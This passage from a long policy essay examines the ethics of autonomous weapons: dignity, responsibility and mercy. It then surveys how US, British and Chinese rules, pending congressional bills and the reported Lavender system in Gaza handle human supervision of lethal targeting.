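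Some writers locate the indignity in what the victim experiences. Heller answers that someone under a bomb or missile usually can't tell whether a person or a program chose him. He also cites the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who thinks a human killer might be worse for the victim, because the victim knows that this person could take pity and won't. Heller adds that a machine's accurate shot would be quicker than bleeding to death from a badly aimed one. (That may be true of a robot with a rifle, but most small drones explode.)

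#### How much should dignity count?

Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, whom Heller quotes, treat dignity as an objection to autonomous weapons that no improvement in the weapons could override. Heller thinks nobody can refute this view, because people either accept its premises or don't. But we can still consider the consequences of an absolute rule. In an example from the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, using autonomous weapons reduces the civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000. An absolute rule would require the army to accept 9,000 more civilian deaths so that a human chose which enemy soldiers to kill.

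A defender of the rule could cite the German judges who refused to let the air force sacrifice airline passengers to save people on the ground, but those passengers were innocent. A human pilot may kill the enemy soldiers, so their dignity doesn't protect them from death here. Even the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, who has called autonomous weapons evil in themselves, accepts that killing fewer civilians would be a strong argument for them. It seems better to treat dignity as a reason that can be outweighed, and that matters more for the man in the restaurant than for the men at the launcher.

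It is also unclear whether dignity protects people inside the objects a weapon targets. Türk wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target human beings", and the ICRC proposes nearly the same prohibition. Neither would cover a drone that targets tanks, although it kills the crew. If someone must consider each life before it is taken, the tank crew have as strong a complaint as the men at the launcher. In one way their complaint is stronger, because the drone detects only the tank and not the people inside.

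There are good practical reasons for treating tanks differently. A tank is easier to recognise than a fighter, and it stays dangerous whoever is driving it. But these reasons concern mistakes and threats, and we have assumed that the machine makes no mistakes. The dignity argument supports the ICRC's line only in its narrower version, which says the wrong is classifying a human being as a target. That version also had the odd consequence about the medic discussed earlier.

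### Who would be to blame?

In 2007, before most of this debate, Sparrow argued that it is unethical to use weapons with sophisticated AI "unless someone can be held responsible for the decisions they make" (quoted in Heller). He had in mind a weapon that learns from experience and might kill people it shouldn't, such as soldiers who have surrendered.

Sparrow considered who could be blamed for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. The programmers can say they warned the army about the weapon's limits and couldn't predict what it would learn. The commander sent it out, but the more the weapon acts on its own, the less its choices reflect the commander's orders. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed. He thought this made the weapon unacceptable, because an army has a duty to the people it kills to ensure that someone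 can answer for their deaths.

Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves without being fully responsible for what they do. The comparison can be used against him. Most people blame adults for sending children to fight, whether or not the adults could predict whom the children would kill. In the same way, a commander who has no idea what a learning weapon will do is reckless to use it. If the commander does have a good idea, the gap in responsibility is much smaller. An army can also end the weapon's learning before it leaves the factory, so that testers examine the same software that is later deployed.

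A weapon can pass every reasonable test and be used within its limits, but still sometimes kill the wrong person. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that users of autonomous weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck". A commander who accepts a small risk of error on good evidence may have done nothing wrong.

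Heller replies that human soldiers leave the same gap in responsibility. On his reading of international criminal law, a soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance in the honest belief that it is a tank has not committed a war crime, however careless he was. If no subordinate has committed a crime, the commander can't be guilty of failing to prevent one. The 2021 Kabul strike is an example from outside the courtroom. People chose a white Toyota as the target, the strike killed ten civilians, and that December the Pentagon decided not to discipline anyone.

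Heller says that having many people involved can even help investigators. In one of his examples, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for army uniforms and kills several police officers. The officer who activated the weapon didn't know about this weakness, but the programmer who tested it did, so a court could convict the programmer. Heller also cites the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's 2006 judgment in the case of Naser Orić. The judges held that prosecutors of a commander needn't name the subordinates who committed the crimes if they can show that these people belonged to a group under his control.

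Heller thus reduces the argument to a comparison. We have to ask whether machines would cause more deaths for which nobody answers than soldiers do. Suppose that soldiers mistakenly kill 100 civilians in a campaign, and that in 30 of those cases somebody was careless enough to deserve blame. Machines in the same campaign would have killed 40, with somebody to blame in five cases. The machines leave 35 deaths without a culprit and the soldiers leave 70, so on Heller's test the machines do better. But a family whose relative has died would find somebody to blame in 30 per cent of cases if soldiers did the killing, and in only 12.5 per cent if machines did. (The figures are invented.)

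It seems wrong to prefer the 100 deaths because more of them have a culprit. Still, Sparrow could reply that he meant blame, while Heller means convictions. We can blame a careless soldier even if no court will convict him, and he can blame himself and explain to the victim's family what he thought he saw. When an image recogniser misreads a shape, there may be nobody who thought anything about the man it killed.

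States could give the family part of what it wants. The American lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would be liable for the harm its autonomous weapons do, even if no individual is guilty. States could also require a named officer to approve each weapon's limits and answer questions afterwards, although it would be unfair to punish the officer for an error that nobody could have foreseen. Both ideas work better with records of how the weapon came to attack, but states cut the provision for such records from the Geneva text in September.

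Responsibility is therefore a reason to impose conditions on these weapons, and a reason to ban them only while no state meets those conditions. It also applies more widely than dignity does, because a drone looking for an unmanned launcher can still hit a bus, and somebody should answer for that too. But the drone on the forest road attacked the right men for good reasons, so there is no wrongful death to answer for. Sparrow's argument concerns whether the army should have sent it at all, since nobody could be certain that evening that it would find the right men.

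### The freedom not to shoot

George Orwell was fighting in the Spanish Civil War when an enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot fascists, and this man was "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself". (He also admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed.)

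Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, build an argument on the story from Walzer's book. They assume, in the advocates' favor, that autonomous weapons follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. But that law permits soldiers to kill the enemy without ever obliging them to, so they are free to hold back out of pity, on principle, or for no reason they could explain. A weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds removes that freedom, and war could then involve all the force the law allows, all the time. Heyns had a similar worry about losing the moments when a soldier thinks that killing someone would be lawful but awful.

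Shany and Shereshevsky argue that choice itself matters more than compassion. This avoids the usual objection that soldiers who can feel pity can also feel hatred. They think the soldier and the target both keep some dignity as long as the outcome isn't fixed in advance, because the soldier can refuse to fire and the target can hope for that refusal.

I doubt that an open outcome is enough to respect a target's dignity. A drone could roll a die whenever it found an enemy soldier and spare him on a six. Its targets would have some hope, and nobody could predict who would live, but the die seems to add nothing to their dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky would presumably answer that the outcome must depend on a person. But then the argument is again about what people owe each other when they kill, and Heller can ask again about the bomber crew.

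Soldiers are also less free than this account suggests. The law of war doesn't oblige anyone to fire, but armies often do, and a soldier who disobeys a lawful order to attack can expect punishment. Commanders who use machines, on the other hand, remain free to give a weapon a narrower target profile than the law requires, or to leave it switched off. But nobody can decide at the last minute to spare a particular man, and a commander can't make that decision beforehand because he hasn't seen the man.

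Heller objects that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and keeps his temper. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused about 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion can't prevent a killing that the soldier believes is right. He adds that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers kill when the law allows it. But that figure comes from the Vietnam War and counts soldiers who fired at the enemy, so it doesn't show how often soldiers who could have fired chose to spare someone.

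Heller also thinks mercy hardly matters in modern war, because drone operators see people as little more than smudges on a screen. That description is out of date for the small drones used in Ukraine, whose pilots often see a man's face. The Ukrainians who spared Ruslan Anitin in his trench were watching him on video.

His best point is that mercy can get people killed. At Anzio in 1944, some British soldiers saw a German wandering in the spring sunshine and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where their trenches were. If the sergeant was right, other British soldiers suffered because these men spared the German.

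The two stories differ in what the killing would have achieved. Shooting Orwell's runner would have been lawful, but it would have protected nobody at that moment. In Lazar's sense it was probably unnecessary, at least if the man was only carrying a message. The sergeant, however, claimed that the killing at Anzio was necessary. Mercy matters most when the law allows a killing that is hardly needed, which happens quite often in war. The case for mercy is much weaker for the three men at the launcher, because a pilot who spared them would have let their rockets hit the town. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom both sides quote, defends the freedom not to pull the trigger, but he agrees that pity may be out of place towards militiamen who are about to commit a massacre.

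The argument from mercy is weakest when the target is about to kill someone, which is also when the argument from necessity is strongest. An army that took both arguments seriously could let autonomous weapons attack only people who are about to kill someone, and have humans decide whether to attack sleeping soldiers or distant messengers. This rule would be far more restrictive than the law of war.

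Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument might be outweighed if autonomous weapons could greatly reduce suffering, but they think a state should have to make that case when it reviews the weapon. They also accept that a machine that sometimes held back, as people do, would weaken the argument, though they see little sign that any state plans to build one. They don't discuss tanks separately, but a soldier can also spare a tank crew, for instance when he sees them climbing out. Mercy isn't relevant when the target is a missile, because no one is aboard.

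Their position on decision-support systems is harder to accept. They hold that a soldier who defers to the software still has the formal power to refuse, and that this is enough for the argument from choice. They point out that courts convict soldiers who acted under heavy pressure, so the law already treats a constrained choice as a choice. This is a fair point about guilt, but the target has little reason to hope if the person with the power to refuse approves everything. Whether real supervisors do so is an empirical question.

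Another version of the argument concerns orders that nobody should obey. Soldiers can refuse to massacre a village, and Purves and his colleagues fear that a machine would carry out the order. Heller replies that designers could make a weapon unable to attack anyone it recognises as a civilian, and that soldiers seem to obey such orders more often than they refuse them. He may be right about the soldiers, but a government that wanted a massacre could have the restriction removed, and it would need the cooperation of a few engineers instead of several hundred soldiers.

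### From conscience to opinion polls

Shany and Shereshevsky would like states to write human control into a treaty. Failing that, they look for it in existing law, where human rights law seems more promising to them than the law of war because it protects dignity more fully. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, whose members then included Shany and Heyns, said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless they had established that doing so was compatible with the right to life. But the committee didn't say whether such weapons could meet that condition, and Shany and Shereshevsky concede that the right to life itself allows for competing considerations.

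The objection to machines deciding to kill may also have a basis in the law of war. Since 1899, treaties on the law of war have included the Martens clause, under which people remain protected by "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit anything by itself. If it can, public opinion may matter, and campaigners have often cited polls for this reason. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries in December 2020, 62 per cent of respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons. Two thirds of opponents said that it would cross a moral line for machines to kill, and about half said that the weapons would be unaccountable.

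Newer polls come mostly from the United States. Gallup ran one with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security nonprofit, and Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported it that September. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) appeared on 26 February, at the height of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. ARI (2026) published a poll of 2,200 people in March, and YouGov asked a broader question in July.

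| Poll of Americans | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Should the US develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | 39% support, 48% oppose |
| Gallup, 2025 | What if other countries develop them first? | 53% support |
| ITIF, February 2026 | Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | 79% yes |
| ITIF, February 2026 | Should the US research and develop AI-controlled weapons, even if it never deploys them? | 71% yes |
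| ARI, March 2026 | Should the military have safeguards against AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight? | 66% yes, 18% no |
| YouGov, July 2026 | Do you trust AI to make ethical decisions? | 11% yes, 73% no |

The ARI result is hard to use, because someone who cares only about surveillance would also have said yes. YouGov's question wasn't about weapons. The other two polls seem to conflict, since 79 per cent in one want a human always to decide, while 53 per cent in the other would support developing autonomous weapons if other countries did so first. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 32 per cent would have held both views (79 + 53 − 100).

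Someone could consistently want the country to have the weapons ready, perhaps to deter a rival, and still want a human to make every decision to kill. The 71 per cent who support research even without deployment suggest that this position is common. It resembles the policy of keeping suitable software in reserve, which can make restraint safer in a stag hunt.

Support in the Gallup poll rises by 14 percentage points when rivals build the weapons first. So for some of the public, necessity can outweigh the objection, at least to developing the weapons. Risk to soldiers seems to have a similar effect. In survey experiments that Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect US troops. Those experiments came before either army in Ukraine had put AI guidance on cheap drones, and people may answer differently now.

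None of this shows what the public conscience requires. Americans are a small part of the public, a majority can be wrong about who may be killed, and people asked about "autonomous weapons" may be picturing anything from Phalanx to a robot in a film. A more useful survey would describe the three soldiers at the launcher, the man in the restaurant and the runner holding up his trousers, and ask in each case whether software may choose to kill if no person can be reached in time to decide.

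## What do armed forces require of the human supervisor?

The Pentagon does not require that a human always make the final decision to use lethal force, though most Americans in the ITIF poll wanted this. Its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment hours before a weapon finds its target. Most formal supervision happens before or after an attack, so a weapon can pass every check even if nobody is watching when it strikes.

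### From design to strike

When an army wants a new weapon, such as the drone that searches a forest road for rocket launchers, its lawyers should first carry out the review that article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. They check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes superfluous injury, and whether a user can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the Pentagon's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a legal review whenever the Pentagon plans to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

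Legal review of a rifle is fairly easy, because the soldier who fires it will distinguish fighters from civilians. An autonomous drone has to do this itself, so the lawyers reviewing it need to know how often it makes mistakes. The error rate will differ between a forest road and a town, so a useful review would approve the drone only for certain places and targets.

The lawyers therefore depend on the testers. Under the American directive, tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator.

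Confidence of this kind takes a lot of testing. If the drone mistook one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher, the chance of it identifying *n* lorries correctly in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3,000. So the drone has to identify about 3,000 lorries without a mistake before the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. If it makes one mistake, the testers need about 4,700 lorries in total. The lorries must also resemble the ones it will meet in the war. If the enemy starts hiding launchers under tarpaulins, engineers will retrain the software, and strictly speaking the testers have to start again.

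Once the army has the drone, the army's rules of engagement apply. These are orders on when troops may use force and who has to approve it, and they can be stricter than the law. For example, Donald Rumsfeld insisted on approving strikes that might kill more than 30 civilians. With an autonomous weapon, somebody has to turn some of these orders into settings, such as an area, a period and a list of vehicle types.

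The commander who sends the drone also has a legal duty of precaution. An attacker must verify targets, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot who sees children run up to a targeted launcher has to abort. If nobody is watching, the children's presence won't become apparent to anyone, and the software will detect them only if its designers built it to.

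An army should not be able to escape the duty to abort an attack by using drones it can't contact after launch. The law partly prevents this, because attackers must also take all feasible precautions when choosing their weapons. A commander who could have sent a drone with a working video link without much hindering the mission should usually have done so. Where jamming makes the link useless, the commander must take the precautions before launch.

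States have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes, and Pentagon policy requires troops to report credible information about possible violations of the law of war. But misidentifying a target in good faith often isn't a violation. If the same software made the same mistake in five places, five inquiries could each find that nobody broke the law, without anyone noticing the pattern. Airlines avoid this problem by collecting reports of near misses as well as crashes.

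### What is an appropriate level of judgment?

The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose work on public attitudes came up earlier, led the revision. He told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive therefore does not forbid an autonomous weapon that hunts infantry, but the weapon has to pass the reviews.

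The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to an American working paper from 2018, the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the particular function of the weapon. Human judgment need not mean manual control, according to the same paper, as long as people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

The weapon's controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, show the system's status, and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services have to certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can and can't do. These requirements are sensible, but they concern operators who are present. None of them requires an operator to approve each target or to stay in contact with the weapon until it strikes.

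An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, joined by the undersecretary for research and engineering the first time and the undersecretary for acquisition the second. If the weapon's software, missions, surroundings or targets later change substantially, it needs both approvals again. When a drone maker updates its software every few weeks, how often the weapon needs new approval depends heavily on which changes count as substantial.

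The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review, and it doesn't apply to some others at all.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot locks on to a vehicle | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Automatic gun defending a ship from missiles while the crew supervises | No | Supervised local defence against objects |
| Automatic gun that fires at approaching soldiers, with an operator watching | Yes | The exemption for local defence covers only objects |
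| Drone that finds rocket launchers by itself | Yes | It selects its own targets in an attack |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Not covered | It isn't a weapon system |
| Landmine | Not covered | The directive excludes mines |

The exemption for ships and bases fits the argument from speed well. It covers only supervised weapons that defend places or vessels with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and only when the targets are "materiel" (equipment). But a piloted aircraft is also equipment, so the exemption arguably lets a weapon make a lethal decision without senior review. I don't think that is a serious fault when the aircraft is diving at the ship.

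A further exemption is harder to defend. It covers supervised autonomous weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, and it doesn't mention time-critical attacks or people on board. An uncrewed American boat could apparently carry, without senior review, a gun that automatically fires on an approaching crewed boat. In Lazar's terms, the shot might protect no life. The law of war would still apply and an operator would have to watch, but neither fact explains why this weapon should get less scrutiny than one that searches for launchers shelling a town.

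CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* criticises the directive from the other direction. It argues that the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets has become a weapon system, and that the Pentagon should regulate it as one. If officers approve nearly everything such software recommends, it may have more influence than any drone over who dies. But maps and weather forecasts also influence who dies, so the definition needs a limit. A reasonable one would be to include only software that names or ranks particular targets.

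### Waiving the review

The deputy secretary of defense may waive a weapon's required senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but not its legal review.

This is an appeal to necessity. Unlike the necessity defence, it gives permission in advance, and the department that wants the weapon decides whether its own need is urgent. Sometimes the department will be right. If a new kind of drone is killing soldiers every week, waiting through a year of meetings could lead to more deaths than using a somewhat unreliable weapon against the drones.

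An urgent need gives engineers little time to test, so the weapons that skip the review are likely to be those that need it most. A waiver could at least have an end date, like other emergency permissions. Congress has chosen a milder check in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which deals with notifying lawmakers of waivers. That gives them a chance to object, though the public may never hear about a waiver.

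### Judgment or control?

Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control" instead, under which a person must understand an attack, limit it and be able to stop it. The two standards often lead to the same result. For example, a pilot who locks on to a launcher and watches the video meets both standards, and a commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it attacks fails both.

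They differ over the drone that searches the forest road without a radio link. A commander who knows how often it makes mistakes, has studied the road and limits the search to ten minutes may well have exercised appropriate judgment. But nobody can stop the drone once it has left, so the commander doesn't have full control. (Some supporters of meaningful control would accept tight enough limits as a substitute.)

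American officials have a good argument for preferring judgment to control. The crew in the Kabul strike had complete manual control and still killed the wrong people, while a shell that finds a tank on its own may carry out its commander's intentions better than an unguided one. These examples show that control isn't enough, but they don't show that it is unnecessary, and a rule could require both judgment and control wherever the communications link works.

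The American standard is vulnerable to the argument from necessity because what counts as appropriate judgment depends on the circumstances. When speed or jamming leaves an officer little chance to judge, the Pentagon can say that a small amount of judgment is appropriate. Necessity can therefore lower the standard without anyone applying for a waiver. Under a requirement for control, somebody at least has to admit that the operator can't stop the weapon and explain why the army is using it anyway.

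### An overdue rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the defence secretary to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No updated version appears to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest available. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued an update without releasing it.

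The memorandum gives some idea of what the update should contain. It directs the armed forces to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". That definition describes a human on the loop rather than in it. The memorandum's passage on accountability covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but doesn't mention lethal force.

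It also cancels President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with "associated guidance". Part of that guidance had barred agencies from removing the human from decisions critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons. The new memorandum is to have a classified annex, which may contain a replacement.

In April the Pentagon had already approved a revision of another document, its doctrine on how to choose targets. It did not announce the change, but a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV revealed some of the wording. The doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

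That sentence combines the operational argument with the strategic one. As a prediction it is hard to dispute, since almost anything may be required some day. Doctrine can't override the directive, but military staffs use it to plan and train, and an army that trains for fully autonomous systems will find them easier to adopt and harder to do without.

The doctrine also warns that troops must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. It says that AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't supply any. The updated directive would be the natural place for them.

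Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. This can be true now even if the doctrine is right about the future. But the statement describes what the Pentagon does and not what its rules require, and the Pentagon decides which decisions count as critical. (Phalanx does select targets automatically. Presumably the official didn't count it as AI, or didn't count shooting at a missile as a critical decision.)

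Hegseth has been shortening the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo he signed on 28 September. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of getting the information they need. Officials must consider the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that the Pentagon had issued a corrected copy.

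Hegseth is right that delay can kill people, because a base without defences stays vulnerable during legal review. Most of the drones that these weapons shoot down also have nobody on board. But the same approach would be dangerous for weapons that attack people, because an official who has to justify every refusal, but apparently not every approval, has a reason to approve. The memo doesn't change the rules on using counter-drone weapons once troops have them.

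### Putting the rule into law

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive, so some members of Congress want to write the directive's main requirements into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added text that would do this to its draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), most of that text came from a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

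The text also takes much from the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, introduced. Weapons would have to enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Kelly then voted against the whole defence bill, mainly because of its cost and the war with Iran, but the committee approved it by 18 to 9.

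The Senate text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives it more content. A weapon would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it, and to intervene or end its operation
- have a fail-safe that enables manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

This goes further than the existing directive. A drone with no antenna, like those found in Zaporizhzhia, could hardly allow an operator to supervise it. The Pentagon could argue that a drone with a radio allows supervision even if the enemy jams the radio, so much would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted "allow". The records would provide much of the traceability that the United States helped to remove from the Geneva text three months later.

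The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could reveal mistakes that recur in different places. It would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies for everything else. The Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure the weapons work, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

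O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the amendment would effectively override Trump's memorandum. That seems too strong, because the memorandum orders an update to the directive but doesn't tell the Pentagon to remove anyone from the loop, and the Senate text doesn't require a person to approve each target. If the Senate text became law, it would set a minimum that later versions of the directive had to meet.

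In July, a bipartisan group in the U.S. House of Representatives introduced a separate bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. It would require the Pentagon to identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force that involves an autonomous or AI-enabled system. It would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses.

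Because the clause says "or", oversight alone would satisfy it, although the sponsors presented the bill as stopping machines from deciding to kill on their own. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) objects that human judgment can't be reduced to "who clicks last". This clause doesn't require even a click, since an operator could satisfy it by watching a drone choose and attack a man, as long as the operator could have stopped it.

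Another clause is much stricter, perhaps by accident. For the first five years, a commander or operator must verify "any target" using a second source or data not generated by AI alone. Nobody can verify a particular launcher before the drone has found it, so the clause, read literally, would stop the drone from attacking a target it had selected until a person had checked it. That would put a human in the loop for five years. The Pentagon would surely prefer to verify a category of targets in advance.

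The second source also has to be accurate. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who attributes a deadly strike on an Iranian school this year to a database that people had failed to update. The school had once been part of a military compound. An officer who checked the target against that database would have complied with the clause, because people maintained the database, but would have missed the error.

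The House bill exempts missile defence and other systems designed to stop "missiles, munitions, or other weapons" used against the United States or its forces. This exemption is close to the narrow permission that would have answered Emil Michael's missile question, but it doesn't require the incoming weapon to be uncrewed. A crewed bomber is also a weapon, so a court or the Pentagon could read the exemption as covering some lethal decisions.

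The bill would also require a report after one year on how often its rules had prevented or delayed a use of force. This is useful information, but the Pentagon wouldn't have to count the mistaken attacks that the rules prevented. A report that lists only the drawbacks of supervision will make it seem to do more harm than good.

Neither text appears to have become law by early December. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the defence bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and that version contains less about autonomous weapons than the Senate's. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and they could not agree on how much to spend. The separate House bill had gone to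 the Armed Services Committee.

If Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, all these bills lapse and members would have to introduce them again. That might not hurt their chances. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate text, as next in line to chair the Senate committee. A new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

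### Britain and China

The British standard is as flexible as the American one. Britain used to say that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, which it defined narrowly. In November 2021 a defence minister, Baroness Goldie, told the House of Lords that Britain "does not use systems that employ lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement". The new wording could allow any weapon, provided that the human involvement suits the context.

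In an introduction added to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* in 2022, Beldon (2015) welcomed the change. He is a Royal Air Force officer who thinks autonomous weapons could eventually follow the law better than people do, but even he found the meaning of the phrase "open to conjecture". The defence ministry partly explained it in its AI policy of June 2022. It said that people can sometimes exercise control by setting a weapon's limits beforehand, and that real-time supervision may be an unnecessary constraint, giving the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic weapons.

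It is a fair example, for the same reasons as Phalanx, but the policy doesn't restrict the principle to missiles. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. Without a definition, Parliament cannot easily check whether the ministry is doing what it promised.

China's published position sounds stricter than the American directive. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and defined acceptable weapons as those that stay under human control and that a person can suspend at any time. The American directive has no such requirement for every weapon. The launcher-hunting drone without a radio link would not meet China's standard.

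But, as in 2018, China described the unacceptable kind very narrowly, as a weapon that is lethal, has no human control during its entire mission, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, a drone without an antenna is neither acceptable nor unacceptable, because nobody can suspend it but it doesn't learn by itself. The paper also describes what China wants other states to agree to, which may be quite different from what the Chinese army requires of its own operators.

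## Does the human supervisor decide in practice?

An officer who must approve every target can refuse any of them. Whether that power affects who dies depends on how often officers use it and whether they refuse the right targets.

A rough measure of what an officer's judgment adds is the percentage of the software's correct recommendations that the officer approves, minus the percentage of its wrong ones that the officer approves. An officer who approves 98 per cent of both adds nothing, even though the occasional refusal looks careful. One who approves 95 per cent of the correct recommendations and 20 per cent of the wrong ones is plainly deciding something. No army seems to publish these figures, so the evidence comes from leaks, inquiries into disasters and experiments.

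### Twenty seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, a decision-support system that the Israeli army had used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with militants. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 of them at one point, according to Fortune (2024).

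The report relied on six intelligence officers, as Utrecht University notes. None gave their name, and Fortune could not verify what they said. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the machine had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer said that people acted as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

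At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks would take one officer about 206 hours, or a little over five working weeks. The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, which would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. That rate reportedly came from the army's own check of several hundred names. If the sample was 300, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000.

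The army did not attack everyone on the list, so its 37,000 names are not a count of the dead. Nobody has shown that officers checked every name, or that they typically spent 20 seconds on each one.

Still, the check this officer described could catch only one kind of mistake. It would remove a woman whom Lavender had marked, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had bought a militant's old phone. If one in ten of the 3,700 were women (an invented figure), the check would remove 370 people and leave 3,330, so *b* would be 0.9.

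Spending an hour on each name would have taken 37,000 hours, or 37 days for a hundred analysts working ten hours a day. Israel had called up some 300,000 reservists, though few were trained analysts. The army would have had to attack more slowly during the review, and some of its intelligence officers had wanted to attack faster. In a book published in 2021 under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, proposed a machine that would remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. (Lifeboat Foundation's *‘Lavender’* reprints the passage in which +972 identifies him.) An army that sees approval as a bottleneck has a reason to spend little time on it.

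The Israeli army answered that the software's output was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army's statement did not deny that Lavender existed. The army described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, denied using AI to identify militants, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The army could have had this rule even if an officer spent only 20 seconds on a name, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

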